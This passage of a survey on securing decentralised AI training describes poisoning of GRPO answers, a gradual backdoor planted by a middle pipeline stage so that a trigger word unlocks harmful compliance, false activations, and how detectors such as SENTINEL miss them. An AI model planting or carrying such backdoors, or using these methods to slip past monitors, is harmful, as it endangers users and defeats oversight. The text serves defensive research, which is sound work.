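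Like UBAR's accuracy test, the alarm misses backdoors that leave ordinary accuracy intact. It is also unclear why the alarm works against a 40% coalition, because honest neighbours with different data should keep the disagreement high. Bouhaddi and Adi do not report a false alarm rate.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse's SybilWall instead treats similarity as suspicious. It assumes that one attacker's fake identities share the same training data and goal, so their models look alike. It adapts FoolsGold, a rule for federated learning. Each peer keeps a sum of all the models each neighbour has sent, and gives little weight to neighbours whose sums point in nearly the same direction. The peer leaves its own model out of the comparison and always gives it the highest weight.

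A peer with only one fake neighbour has nothing to compare it with, so every peer also forwards one signed sum from elsewhere in the network to each neighbour in every round. The sum is picked at random, but nearby sources are more likely to be chosen. By default, each additional link a sum has travelled reduces its weight in the draw by 55%. The receiver uses forwarded sums only for comparison and never averages them into its model. If the attacker is active under another name a few links away, the resemblance between the sums can expose both names.

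Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall on four image datasets, with very uneven data and 99 honest peers that had at most eight links each. They report that it was the only method with consistent accuracy across the attack scenarios. Attackers with fewer fake identities were more successful, so the method makes extra identities less useful. But it has no specific defence against an attacker with a single identity, whose model doesn't resemble any other peer's.

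SybilWall also relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that every peer has at least one honest neighbour, which rules out eclipse attacks, and sends the same model to all its neighbours, which rules out equivocation. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each fake identity. In principle, an attacker could also copy an honest peer's models and sign them as its own, which would make the honest peer look fake.

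Most robust rules treat a model as suspicious if it is far from the others, whereas SybilWall looks for models that are too similar to each other. A coalition facing both checks would try to keep its models close enough to the rest to pass the first, but different enough from each other to seem to come from separate people.

### Decisions that a server used to make

In federated training, the server supplies the starting model, announces each round and keeps the list of clients. Without a server, peers have to agree on all this themselves, with malicious peers taking part.

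At the start of training, peers can generate identical random parameters from an agreed random seed. A peer that joins later cannot generate the current model this way and must get it from others. In data parallelism all honest replicas are identical, so the newcomer can ask several peers for a hash of the model and download the version whose hash most of them report. An attacker with enough fake identities can win this vote. In gossip training every peer has a different model, so there is no single correct version to vote on.

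Peers also need a common schedule and a rule for departures. RPEL, for example, assumes that all peers share a clock. If a peer falls silent, the others cannot tell whether it has lost its connection or is stalling them, and a strict deadline will exclude some honest volunteers. SybilWall tolerates interruptions, but a returning peer has to skip one extra round because it needs two consecutive sums to work out a neighbour's latest model by subtraction.

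Finally, somebody has to decide who is linked to whom and who checks whose work. Random assignment would stop attackers from choosing their positions or their auditors, but only if they cannot influence the random numbers. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use a procedure that descends from a 1983 protocol for tossing a coin by telephone:

1. Each peer picks a random number and publishes a hash of it, combined with the peer's name and a long random string.
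2. Once all the hashes have arrived, the peers reveal their numbers and strings, and everyone checks them against the hashes.
3. The peers combine the numbers digit by digit. In binary, a digit of the result is 1 if an odd number of peers have a 1 there.

The hashes stop anyone from changing a number after seeing the others. The name stops a peer from reusing another's hash, and the long string stops attackers from finding a number by hashing likely values. If at least one peer picks its number at random and keeps it secret until step 2, nobody can predict the result.

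When peers reveal numbers to produce a shared random result, the last to reveal its number can calculate the result before the others. If it dislikes the result, it can withhold its number and force a repeat. In a single coin toss, one forced repeat raises the chance of its preferred outcome from 50% to 75%. Gorbunov and colleagues ban peers that do this and start again without them, so the attacker loses an identity with each repeat. They note that no procedure can make the bias negligible when most participants are dishonest, and a Sybil attack could create such a majority.

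### A worked case: peers that audit each other's gradients

Gorbunov and colleagues built a complete training protocol around these random numbers. It uses data parallelism on a public dataset, lets every peer contact every other, and assumes that fewer than half are malicious. One training step works as follows:

1. A public random number determines which examples each peer must use, so anyone can repeat its calculation.
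2. Each peer computes its gradient, divides it into as many parts as there are peers, and publishes a hash of each part.
3. Every peer is responsible for one part. It collects that part from all the others, combines the versions by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers draw a shared random number and use it to check the combined parts.
5. The same number selects one or more validators and the peer that each must check. A validator repeats that peer's gradient calculation and compares it with the published hashes, instead of computing a gradient of its own for the next step.

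The check in step 4 works because, in centred clipping, the differences between the inputs and the correct result add up to zero once any difference larger than the limit is shortened to it. With inputs of 1, 2 and 9 and a limit of 3, the correct result is 3. The differences are −2, −1 and 6, and shortening the 6 to 3 makes them add up to zero. If the responsible peer claimed 5, the shortened differences would be −3, −3 and 3, which add up to −3.

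Sending whole gradients to everyone for this check would take too much traffic. The peers instead use the random number to choose a direction, and each publishes only how far its shortened difference points that way. The responsible peer has already published a hash of its result, so it cannot adapt a false result to the direction. The extra traffic grows with the square of the number of peers but does not depend on model size.

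If a validator reports an error, all peers repeat the disputed calculation and ban whoever was wrong, including a validator that made a false accusation. Only the victim can see some offences, such as a peer sending it no data. In those cases, the victim can have the offender removed without proof, but it must leave too. If seven of 16 peers are malicious and one uses this rule to remove an honest peer, six of the remaining 14 are malicious, so their share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%. This deterrent depends on identities being scarce, because an attacker benefits from the exchange if it can replace a lost identity more easily than an honest volunteer can rejoin.

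If seven of 16 peers are malicious and one peer acts as validator at each step, the validator has a 9/16 chance of being honest. If it is equally likely to check any of the other 15 peers, a peer that sends a false gradient has a 3.75% chance of being checked by an honest validator. An attacker can therefore send about 27 false gradients on average before an honest validator catches it. Spacing them out does not increase that number, and clipping limits the harm each one does.

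In tests on CIFAR-10, seven of 16 peers behaved normally for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough to defend against every attack except one in which the false gradients stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. Defending against that attack required two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power. The peers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps, and the model regained its earlier accuracy. Without attacks, strong clipping reduced the final accuracy by only 0.6%.

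The protocol also worked when seven of the 16 machines pretraining ALBERT-large, an early language model, were malicious. Gorbunov and colleagues left the subtlest attacks out of this experiment because attackers would have struggled to carry them out efficiently. Their validators depend on public data and on calculations that give the same result on different machines (see "Checking that a stranger did the assigned work").

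#### Admitting peers after training has started

The basic protocol starts with a fixed list of peers and can remove peers but not add them. To admit newcomers, Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period. A newcomer must prove that it has computed correct gradients over many consecutive steps before its gradients are used. This is meant to keep an attacker's influence proportional to its computing power, however many identities it uses.

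The method of Gorbunov and colleagues, which they call a heuristic, partly answers Douceur's objection to testing identities one after another. If the test is a puzzle, an attacker can solve it once and reuse the machine for the next identity. Under this method, a peer that has passed probation still has to compute gradients in every step. If the attacker moves the machine to another identity, the first has to send false gradients or nothing, and risks a ban. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can still obtain most of the identities.

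This requires honest newcomers to do computation that does not contribute to the model. A volunteer with an unreliable connection may have to repeat this work, because the protocol treats a missed deadline as a violation.

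## Attacks through shared answers and through pieces of a model

The averaging rules and gradient audits described so far suit peers that exchange updates to a whole model. Peers that train a large language model together often exchange written answers or activations instead (see "How models are trained without a central server"). No rule can average two written answers, and a peer that holds a middle part of a split model may have nothing to compare its input with.

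### One reward for every word

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a simple program scores them. In mathematics, an answer typically scores 1 if it has the right format and the right final result, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage over the rest of the group:

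Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If three of twelve answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO is vulnerable because it applies a single number to every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. If a correct solution begins with an irrelevant sentence, training reinforces that sentence along with the calculation. In the shared version of GRPO, every peer writes some of the answers, sends them to the others, scores everything it receives and trains its own model on the scored answers. A malicious peer can therefore add text to correct answers, and the honest peers' own scoring programs will reward the added text.

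In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) present what they believe are the first attacks of this kind. They distinguish two ways to divide the work. In horizontal training, all peers answer the same questions, and each contributes part of the group of answers to each question. In vertical training, each peer picks its own questions and writes the whole group of answers to each. A vertical attacker has more control because it chooses the question and writes both the poisoned answers and the ones GRPO compares them with.

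How strongly a group pulls the model towards the addition depends on how many of its answers are poisoned. If a share q of the answers are poisoned and correct, and all the others score 0, their combined pull is

q · A = √( q · (1 − q) )

This pull is greatest, at 0.5, when half the group is poisoned, but it is still 0.4 when only a fifth is. It weakens as honest peers learn the task, because their correct answers raise the group's mean reward. If every answer is correct, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. The attacker therefore has the most influence early in training, when honest peers still get most questions wrong.

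### What the honest models learned

In the main experiments, four peers, one of them malicious, trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models to solve school mathematics problems, either in words or by writing short programs. The malicious peer's answers had the right final result but contained one of four additions: a fixed phrase, the false sum 2 + 2 = 5, code that loads a library of the attacker's choice, or unnecessary text that made the answer longer.

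After about 40 rounds of training, almost 100% of the honest models' answers contained the phrase. The false sum reached a success rate of about 90%, and some of the failures were other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3. The honest models' accuracy also dropped on new questions that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The library appeared in just over half of the programs, and many of the others did not need any of its functions. The attack on length more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, which would make the finished model more expensive to run. These results are averages over five runs of 100 rounds.

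Most of the attacks took longer to work on models twice as large, as one would expect if better models leave less room for the attacker's advantage. The share of malicious answers mattered a great deal in the horizontal arrangement, where the phrase failed to spread when very few answers were malicious. In the vertical arrangement, Blagoev and colleagues found that the false sum spread almost as well with fewer malicious participants.

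Keeping the correct answers secret did not help either. The attackers generated several solutions to each question and assumed that the most common answer was right. The researchers repeated two of the attacks this way, and both worked as well as before.

Two familiar precautions also offer little protection. Some versions of GRPO penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, but this penalty barely hindered the attack and slowed honest learning. Peers could instead discard answers with unusual scores, much as robust aggregation discards unusual updates, but early in training this would also discard the rare correct answers that the model needs to learn from.

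### Checking answers before learning from them

If all peers hold the same model, a peer can check whether that model could have produced an answer it receives. It runs the answer through its own copy once and looks at how likely each token was. In the experiments, honest peers chose only among the 50 most likely tokens, so any other token showed that the answer did not come from an honest peer. The check stopped the attacks that used the phrase and the library. It did not stop the one that used the false sum, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Peers with different models cannot use the check, because each would need a copy of every sender's model.

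A separate language model can also judge each answer. It writes a critique and then accepts or rejects the answer, and a rejected answer scores 0. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the phrase and the library did not spread. The false sum spread until about round 50, and then the honest models unlearned it.

The table shows what percentage of answers different judges accepted. The honest answers were good solutions from the dataset.

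| Judge | Answers with the false sum | Answers with the phrase | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, critique first | 1.5 | 3.8 | 75 |
| 14 billion parameters, decision only | 19 | 86 | 95 |
| 7 billion parameters, critique first | 7.4 | 38 | 83 |
| 32 billion parameters, critique first | 1.2 | 37 | 96 |

The judge that caught nearly all the poisoned answers also rejected a quarter of the good ones. The largest judge was the best at mathematics but often ignored the irrelevant phrase. Small differences in the table mean little because there were only 100 poisoned answers of each kind. The protection also takes a lot of compute, because every peer has to run a judge about nine times the size of the model it is training.

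Blagoev and colleagues tried to avoid this overhead by using the model being trained to judge the answers. It ended up accepting all of them, because GRPO rewarded it for correct answers but never for rejecting poisoned ones.

Neither defence stopped the overlong answers. The attacker had asked the shared model for many solutions to each question and submitted the longest correct one. Every token was therefore plausible and every step could be correct, so the judge had no errors to flag. Honest peers also sometimes write long answers, and the harm comes only from the attacker consistently selecting them. A maximum length for each type of task would limit the damage, but a strict limit would also cut off answers to hard questions that need long reasoning.

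Peers could detect any altered answer if they could repeat each other's calculations exactly from a published random seed (see "Checking that a stranger did the assigned work"). Even this would stop padding only if attackers could not choose their own seeds. Otherwise, they could try many seeds and submit the longest answer. None of the attackers in these tests adapted to the defences. An adaptive attacker could, for example, include text in its answer that manipulates the judge, which the researchers left to future work.

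### Why a false activation spreads through a split model

When peers split a model into pipeline stages, each stage depends on what the previous one sends. A toy model with three stages shows how far the effects of one false message can spread. Each stage multiplies its input by a single parameter, and the parameters are 2, 3 and 1. Given an input of 1, the model outputs 6, which is correct, so no parameter should change.

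Now the peer in the middle computes 6 but sends −6. The last peer outputs −6, which is 12 too low. If the error is half the squared difference, the last peer calculates a gradient of (−12) · (−6) = 72 for its parameter. With a learning rate of 0.01, it changes the parameter from 1 to 0.28. The middle peer then sends back the gradient of the error with respect to its own input, (−12) · 3 = −36, and the first peer changes its parameter from 2 to 2.36. Both honest peers have damaged their own part of the model by following the rules.

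A false activation therefore disturbs the calculations of all later stages and the parameter updates of every stage, while a false gradient sent back affects only the stages before the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that activations have much larger values than gradients, which leaves more room for damaging changes. The error may also grow from layer to layer and become noticeable only several stages later, where a detector could blame an honest peer.

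Lu, Yuan and colleagues were the first to attack this arrangement, in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023). They explain that defences from federated learning do not work here because a stage in a single pipeline receives only one set of activations and has no others to compare it with. More pipelines would provide comparisons, but activations depend heavily on the text being processed, so an average over different texts is a poor estimate of the right value.

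They fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion parameters, split among six machines. In a fixed share of training steps, one of the middle stages either reversed the sign of its activations or sent back random numbers instead of gradients. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a small model trained on scientific abstracts, reversing the signs in 70% of steps raised perplexity from 23 to 1,384. Reversing them in 30% of steps seemed to do no harm, and perplexity was slightly lower than without an attack. For a larger model trained on web text, reversing them in 30% of steps raised perplexity from 53 to 989.

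#### Making each peer repeat its predecessor's work

Lu and colleagues propose that each peer check the previous peer's work by repeating it. The checker keeps a copy of the previous peer's layers and receives both their input and their output. A dishonest peer could invent an input and process it correctly, so the peer before it also sends its true output directly to the checker. If the results don't match, a trusted server routes the data around the two suspect stages for that training step.

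This check exposes any single peer that sends a wrong result. It fails if two neighbouring peers collude, because only the second checks the first. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating all the work halves the speed of training.

The experiments are weak evidence of how well the models train under this defence. In the same web-text task, the defended model reached a perplexity of 37 under attack, better than the unattacked model's 53. Lu and colleagues suspect that the ordinary models had overfitted their training text and that skipping layers happened to counteract this.

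### A backdoor from the middle of the model

An attack that ruins the model is easy to notice, even if the culprit is hard to find. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a peer holding a single middle stage of the model can instead plant a backdoor. Such a peer cannot poison the training data because it sees only activations and gradients, not the users' text or the model's replies.

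Before the group starts fine-tuning, the attacker takes a public copy of the model and trains only the layers of its own stage, so that the copy complies with harmful requests that contain a trigger word and refuses those that don't. The attacker then calculates the difference between the changed and the original parameters. During the shared training, it adds this difference to its stage in small steps, while the stage also learns the group's task.

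The test split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four equal stages, and the attacker held the second. During training on conversations about finance, the model's error on new examples was almost the same as without an attack. A separate safety classifier rated the replies to harmful requests. With the trigger word, the share of safe replies fell from 80% to 6%. Fine-tuning alone did some harm, since a model trained without an attacker also gave unsafe replies to 20% of the requests.

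Training the finished model to refuse harmful requests did not remove the gradual backdoor, which still worked on about 60% of those requests. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had added the whole difference at the start. The gradual method was therefore harder to remove as well as harder to notice, although Ersoy and colleagues do not explain why its backdoor lasted longer.

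The attacker has to know the original model and which of its layers the attacker will hold. The original model is usually public when strangers fine-tune it together, and an attacker unsure of its stage could prepare a difference for every stage. Ersoy and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the subject the group trains on, but they report results for only one model and one subject, and they did not test any defence during training.

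### SENTINEL: comparing activations with the recent past

SENTINEL, by Dolatabadi and colleagues, tries to detect false messages without repeating the computation. It is designed for pipelines with several replicas of each stage. All activations and gradients pass between stages through trusted machines called verifiers. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average of the replicas' activations over roughly the last ten steps, using the same formula as momentum (see "Telling honest differences from attacks"). It keeps a similar average of the gradients passed back, over about five steps.

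The verifier measures how far each new message is from the running average in four ways, including the average difference per value and the share of values with the opposite sign.

It also needs to know how much distance is normal. The verifier therefore keeps the distances of accepted messages from the last 100 steps and flags a new distance d if

| d − median | ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

A quarter of the recent distances lie below q₁ and a quarter above q₃. Suppose q₁ is 0.9, the median is 1.0 and q₃ is 1.1. With k at its usual starting value of 1.5, the verifier flags distances of 0.7 or less and 1.3 or more. It then adjusts k to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. The limits shift as the model changes during training.

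A flagged message does not count towards the running average. The verifier also warns those further along the pipeline, so that they do not blame honest peers for the consequences. During the backward pass, the affected peers receive the running average of the gradients instead of the corrupted ones. A peer loses its place after five violations, or immediately if a distance is a hundred times over the limit. Every 100 consecutive clean steps remove one violation from its record.

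The verifiers need the memory of earlier steps. In one test, attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, and the verifiers could compare each message only with the current average. Just 23% of the peers they banned were malicious, and training failed. This supports Lu and colleagues' doubts about averaging activations over different texts, but the running average smooths out much of the variation between texts. With the running average, the verifiers caught every attacker, and few or none of the peers they banned were honest.

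#### Attacks that SENTINEL caught and missed

The main experiments used 128 machines to train a model with 600 million parameters, with 16 stages and eight replicas of each stage. Two of the eight peers at each stage were malicious. The table shows the validation loss (the error in predicting new text) for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL | Malicious peers caught |
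|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| All activations replaced by zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations replaced by noise in the normal range | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced by noise in the normal range | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| All gradients reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Signs of 1% of gradient values reversed | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

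SENTINEL caught the attacks that would have ruined the model and missed some that did less damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that messages below the detection limit can keep training away from a good solution only by a distance proportional to that limit. The remaining damage is not always trivial, since a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 19% higher perplexity, and SENTINEL would never remove the attackers responsible.

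The largest model had 4 billion parameters and trained on 176 machines. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. Results varied more between set-ups than the main table shows. On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL missed every peer that added noise to its activations. When attackers on the same model sent outdated activations, it caught them all, but more than 60% of the peers it banned were honest.

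Coordination also makes detection harder. In the main experiments, only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. In a separate test, SENTINEL remained effective with up to 60% of the attackers acting together, but above that it wrongly flagged many more honest peers.

#### What SENTINEL takes for granted

The method relies on a trusted organiser. The organiser must run the verifiers, and only honest peers may hold the first and last stages, which handle the text and calculate the error. Training must also begin with honest peers alone (for 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments) so that the verifiers can learn what is normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues say that organisers commonly start a run on their own machines and admit volunteers later. They put the cost of a verifier at about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains a stage.

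Finally, malicious peers must make up fewer than half of each stage, which is a stricter condition than an honest majority overall. The experiments guaranteed this by placing the same number of attackers at every stage, but an open network would have to assign peers at random. Suppose a quarter of a large pool of volunteers is malicious, and volunteers can serve in 14 stages with eight replicas each. The probability that at least half the peers in a given stage are malicious is 11%, and the probability that this happens in at least one of the 14 stages is 82%.

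More replicas make this much less likely. The paper's bound gives no guarantee with eight replicas per stage. With 100 replicas in each of 16 stages, it guarantees an honest majority in every stage with 99% probability if at most about 30% of all peers are malicious.

### Could SENTINEL catch the gradual backdoor?

Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude backdoors from the scope of SENTINEL, which would probably miss the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted. Because the attacker designed its changes to keep the model behaving normally without the trigger, the activations on ordinary text are unlikely to look very unusual. The attacker also adds the changes in small instalments, and SENTINEL's running average adapts as the stage changes. The proof about undetected messages doesn't help either, because it concerns the training error, which this backdoor hardly affects.

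SENTINEL caught attackers who knew how it worked and slowly shifted their messages in one direction. But that attack was meant to disrupt training, and it raised the loss to 7.8 when there was no verification, so the false activations must have differed greatly from honest ones.

Replicas could be a greater obstacle for the attacker. In the backdoor experiment, the attacker was the only peer holding its stage. In a network like SENTINEL's, the replicas of a stage regularly synchronise their parameters, so the attacker would have to spread its change to the other replicas through this exchange. SENTINEL does not check the exchange, and its designers recommend robust aggregation rules to protect it. However, a small, steady push in one direction is hardest for these rules to stop (see "Averaging rules that tolerate malicious neighbours").

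Duplication has a better chance of detecting this attack. If the next peer keeps a separately trained copy of the attacker's layers, that copy lacks the secret instalments, so its results differ slightly from the attacker's. The checker would then have to distinguish these differences from the small ones that hardware produces even when peers are honest.

### Keeping participants from assembling the whole model

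Splitting a model also creates an incentive to steal it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which people who contribute computing power earn a share of what users pay for the finished model. Anyone with a complete copy could run it without paying them. No peer holds more than one piece at a time, but an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it has held every piece.

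The proposed remedy is to keep changing the pieces so that those taken at different times do not work together. For example, if two stages multiply by 2 and by 3, the model multiplies by 6. The peers agree on a random number, say 5. The first multiplies its parameter by 5 and the second divides its parameter by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6, and the product is still 6. They discard the number and later repeat the procedure with 4, which gives 40 and 0.15. An attacker who combines the earlier 10 with the later 0.15 gets 1.5 instead of 6, which is useless.

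In a real model, the random numbers are large matrices that rotate the activations, and the next stage reverses the rotation. Language models also contain shortcuts that carry activations past some layers, and because of them each stage depends on the rotations at both its ends. An attacker therefore needs all the stages from within three consecutive changes. If p is the attacker's share of all machines, R the number of replicas of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of changes, the probability that it succeeds is

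1 − ( 1 − ( 1 − (1 − p)³ᴿ )ˢ )ᵀ⁻²

This assumes that the network assigns machines to stages at random after every change. With 10 replicas, 16 stages and 1,000 changes, an attacker with 1% of the machines has less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Without the changes, the same attacker would be practically certain to succeed. An attacker with 3% of the machines has a 24% chance even with the changes, and one with 5% is close to certain to succeed. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, but in this example about 98% would need to be. Leaving peers at the same stage for longer would make the attack harder.

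A 1-billion-parameter model assembled from pieces taken at different times was no better than a model with random parameters. An attacker can still try to repair such a model by further training, but this took at least 60% of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. The protection added 1.6% to training time. During use, with a change every 30 seconds, it added 3% to response time. These figures come from simulations on a single machine, so delays on a real network could be longer.

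The scheme assumes that the network already checks whether peers send valid activations. SENTINEL, which several of the same researchers developed, could not do this without modification, because the activations look completely different after each rotation and the verifier's running average no longer applies. A verifier that knew the rotation could convert its average, but it would then hold the information that peers are supposed to discard.

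Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method also prevents people from inspecting or disabling the model's weights. It could therefore help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and keep public records of it. This would reveal open misbehaviour, but it would miss a backdoor unless a tester happened to use the trigger. To search the weights, an investigator would need at least one peer from every stage to cooperate at nearly the same time.

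## Checking that a stranger did the assigned work

Robust averaging and statistical monitoring are designed to catch unusual results. A group can also check directly whether a peer's result is correct for its assigned task. In Gorbunov and colleagues' method, for example, validators repeat another peer's gradient calculation. Direct checking can catch a false result that looks normal and clear an honest one that looks unusual, but how much it proves depends on what the checker compares.

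### Four separate claims

Suppose a group gives a peer 100 web pages and asks for the gradient of the current model on them. A check might establish any of four claims:

1. The peer did the computation.
2. It used the assigned data.
3. The data were clean.
4. The result helps the model.

A peer could compute a full gradient on pages it already had, to avoid downloading the assigned ones. Even if it uses the assigned pages, somebody may have planted a backdoor trigger in them before the group collected them. Harmless pages may still be copies of text the model already knows, in which case the gradient doesn't improve the model.

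An improvement in the model does not prove that the data were clean either. In experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, poisoned mathematics answers still had correct final results and could teach a model to solve problems, so a group that tests only whether an update improves the model's score would accept them.

Most of the methods below address only the first two claims. They work best when the group chooses the data from a collection it trusts. If peers train on private data, a checker can at most confirm that a peer used the data it committed to beforehand, for example by publishing a hash.

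### Why honest machines disagree

The obvious check is to repeat the calculation and compare the results, but two machines that both do the work correctly often get slightly different results. This happens because computers round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

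Real machines keep more digits, but the same thing happens in the last few. GPUs split long sums among many processing units, and different GPU models split them differently. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adds that even on a single device, the arrangement of the numbers in memory can change the order in which they are added. Software versions also affect the result.

These differences grow during training because each step starts from the slightly different result of the last. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of a small image classifier with the same initial parameters and batches, and measured how far the repetition was from the original as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The difference was about 0.1% when they repeated one step at a time, and 96% when they repeated the whole run. A checker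 who compares only the finished models can therefore hardly tell an honest repetition from an unrelated model, and has to check short stretches of training instead.

The checker can either make all machines calculate in the same order, so that honest results match exactly, or accept any result within a certain tolerance. The first option slows training, and the second lets an attacker alter results within that tolerance without being caught.

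#### Fixing the order of operations

Arun and colleagues took the first option with a software library called RepOps. Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's computing time, and each entry of the result is a sum of many products. With RepOps, a GPU can calculate different entries at the same time, but it adds the products within each entry in a fixed order.

The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. On a T4, which has 16 gigabytes, it took 374% longer, or nearly five times as long. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on an A100 with 80 gigabytes. RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers, although developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save memory. It also reproduced only calculations on a single GPU, so it did not yet cover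 models split between machines.

Arun and colleagues compare this with a method by Srivastava and colleagues, in which machines calculate with extra digits and then round. The peer records which way it rounded in close cases so that the checker can round the same way. The method slowed GPT-2 training by only 20% to 40%, but it produced 18 megabytes of records per training step for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. It also assumes that hardware differences affect only the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

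If a checker could reproduce a peer's updates exactly, it could detect even subtle tampering. For example, a peer that adds a backdoor to its pipeline stage in small steps, as in the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, could no longer pass off the changes as rounding errors.

### Repeating all or some of the work

With full duplication, two peers do every task and the group compares their results, so half of the group's computing power goes to checking. Matching results prove nothing if both peers belong to the same attacker. If the results differ, the group knows one is wrong, but not which. Adding a third peer allows a majority vote but raises the share spent on checking to two thirds.

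In random recomputation, an auditor repeats a random sample of the tasks and keeps the selection secret until the peers have submitted their results. Auditing 2% of the batches adds about 2% to the total computation. Because the auditor misses most individual faked results, the method relies on penalties to discourage cheating. It also relies on peers being unable to influence who audits whom (see "Fake identities, coalitions and agreement among strangers").

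#### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Duplication becomes more useful if a third party can settle disagreements with little computation. Canetti and colleagues showed how to do this for ordinary computer programs with a method called refereed delegation. If two machines start from the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step at which they diverged, and the referee has to repeat only that step. Verde applies this method to neural networks. It assumes all machines use RepOps or something similar, because otherwise honest peers would diverge too.

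Suppose two peers each claim to have trained a model for 8,000 steps, but their final models differ.

1. Each peer sends the referee hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, which are saved states of the training run. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. The peers repeat those 400 steps and send 20 new hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. Another round narrows it to one.
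3. For that step, each peer lists every operation in order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists disagree.
4. If the peers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed design of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the last state they agreed on. If they disagree only about the output, the referee repeats that one operation.

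The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, so an ordinary computer may be enough. In a dispute, the peers have to repeat a little over 5% of the training. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 reduces this to about 1%, but for an 8-billion-parameter model it raises storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

Verde needs only one honest peer to accept the correct result, whereas a majority vote needs most peers to be honest. If no peer is honest, Verde accepts a false result, and no dispute arises if they all submit the same one. The main overhead is the duplicated work. Two peers that each take 67% longer because of RepOps use 3.3 times as much computing as one peer training normally.

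Verde suits a client who hands a complete job to several providers. In shared training, a peer's calculation also depends on messages from other peers, so the peers would have to record those messages for anyone to repeat the work. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider checkpoint verification ineffective against the attacks they study, in which peers send false activations through a pipeline.

### Proof-of-learning

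Jia and colleagues wanted a peer to be able to prove its work to a checker with different hardware, so they chose to allow a tolerance. In their method, proof-of-learning, the peer keeps a log while it trains. The log contains the model's parameters at regular intervals, the batches used in each step, hashes of the data, and settings such as the learning rate. The checker first confirms that the initial parameters look random or come with their own proof. It then loads a saved model from the log, repeats the training up to the next saved model, and compares the two. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition for a valid log as

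d( θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ) ) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are consecutive sets of parameters in the log, xᵢ is the data used between them, g is the training procedure, d measures distance, and ε is the tolerance.

Keeping the log can add very little work, because developers usually save their models regularly anyway. To limit the work of checking, Jia and colleagues repeat only the largest updates between saved models in each pass through the data. They reasoned that honest training changes a model gradually, so a forger would have to make a suspiciously large jump somewhere. In their experiments, one pass took 390 steps. If the peer saved its model every 12 steps and the checker repeated the five largest updates, the checker would redo 60 steps, or about 15% of the training.

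Even a perfect match does not prove that the peer used the data in the log, because different batches can produce the same gradient. If a model has one parameter, x, and the error on an example a is (x − a)²/2, the gradient for a batch is x minus the average of its examples. A batch containing 1 and 3 then gives the same gradient as one containing 2 and 2. Swapping these batches does not change the trained model, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whose data the model was trained on.

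#### How forgers used the tolerance

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon reported that an attacker who already had a finished model could forge a log for it in less time than honest training takes, even with data that shared no examples with the original data. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that this forgery worked only if the attacker could decide how often the log recorded the model, which the checker should decide instead. But it also identified two weaknesses that do not depend on such settings.

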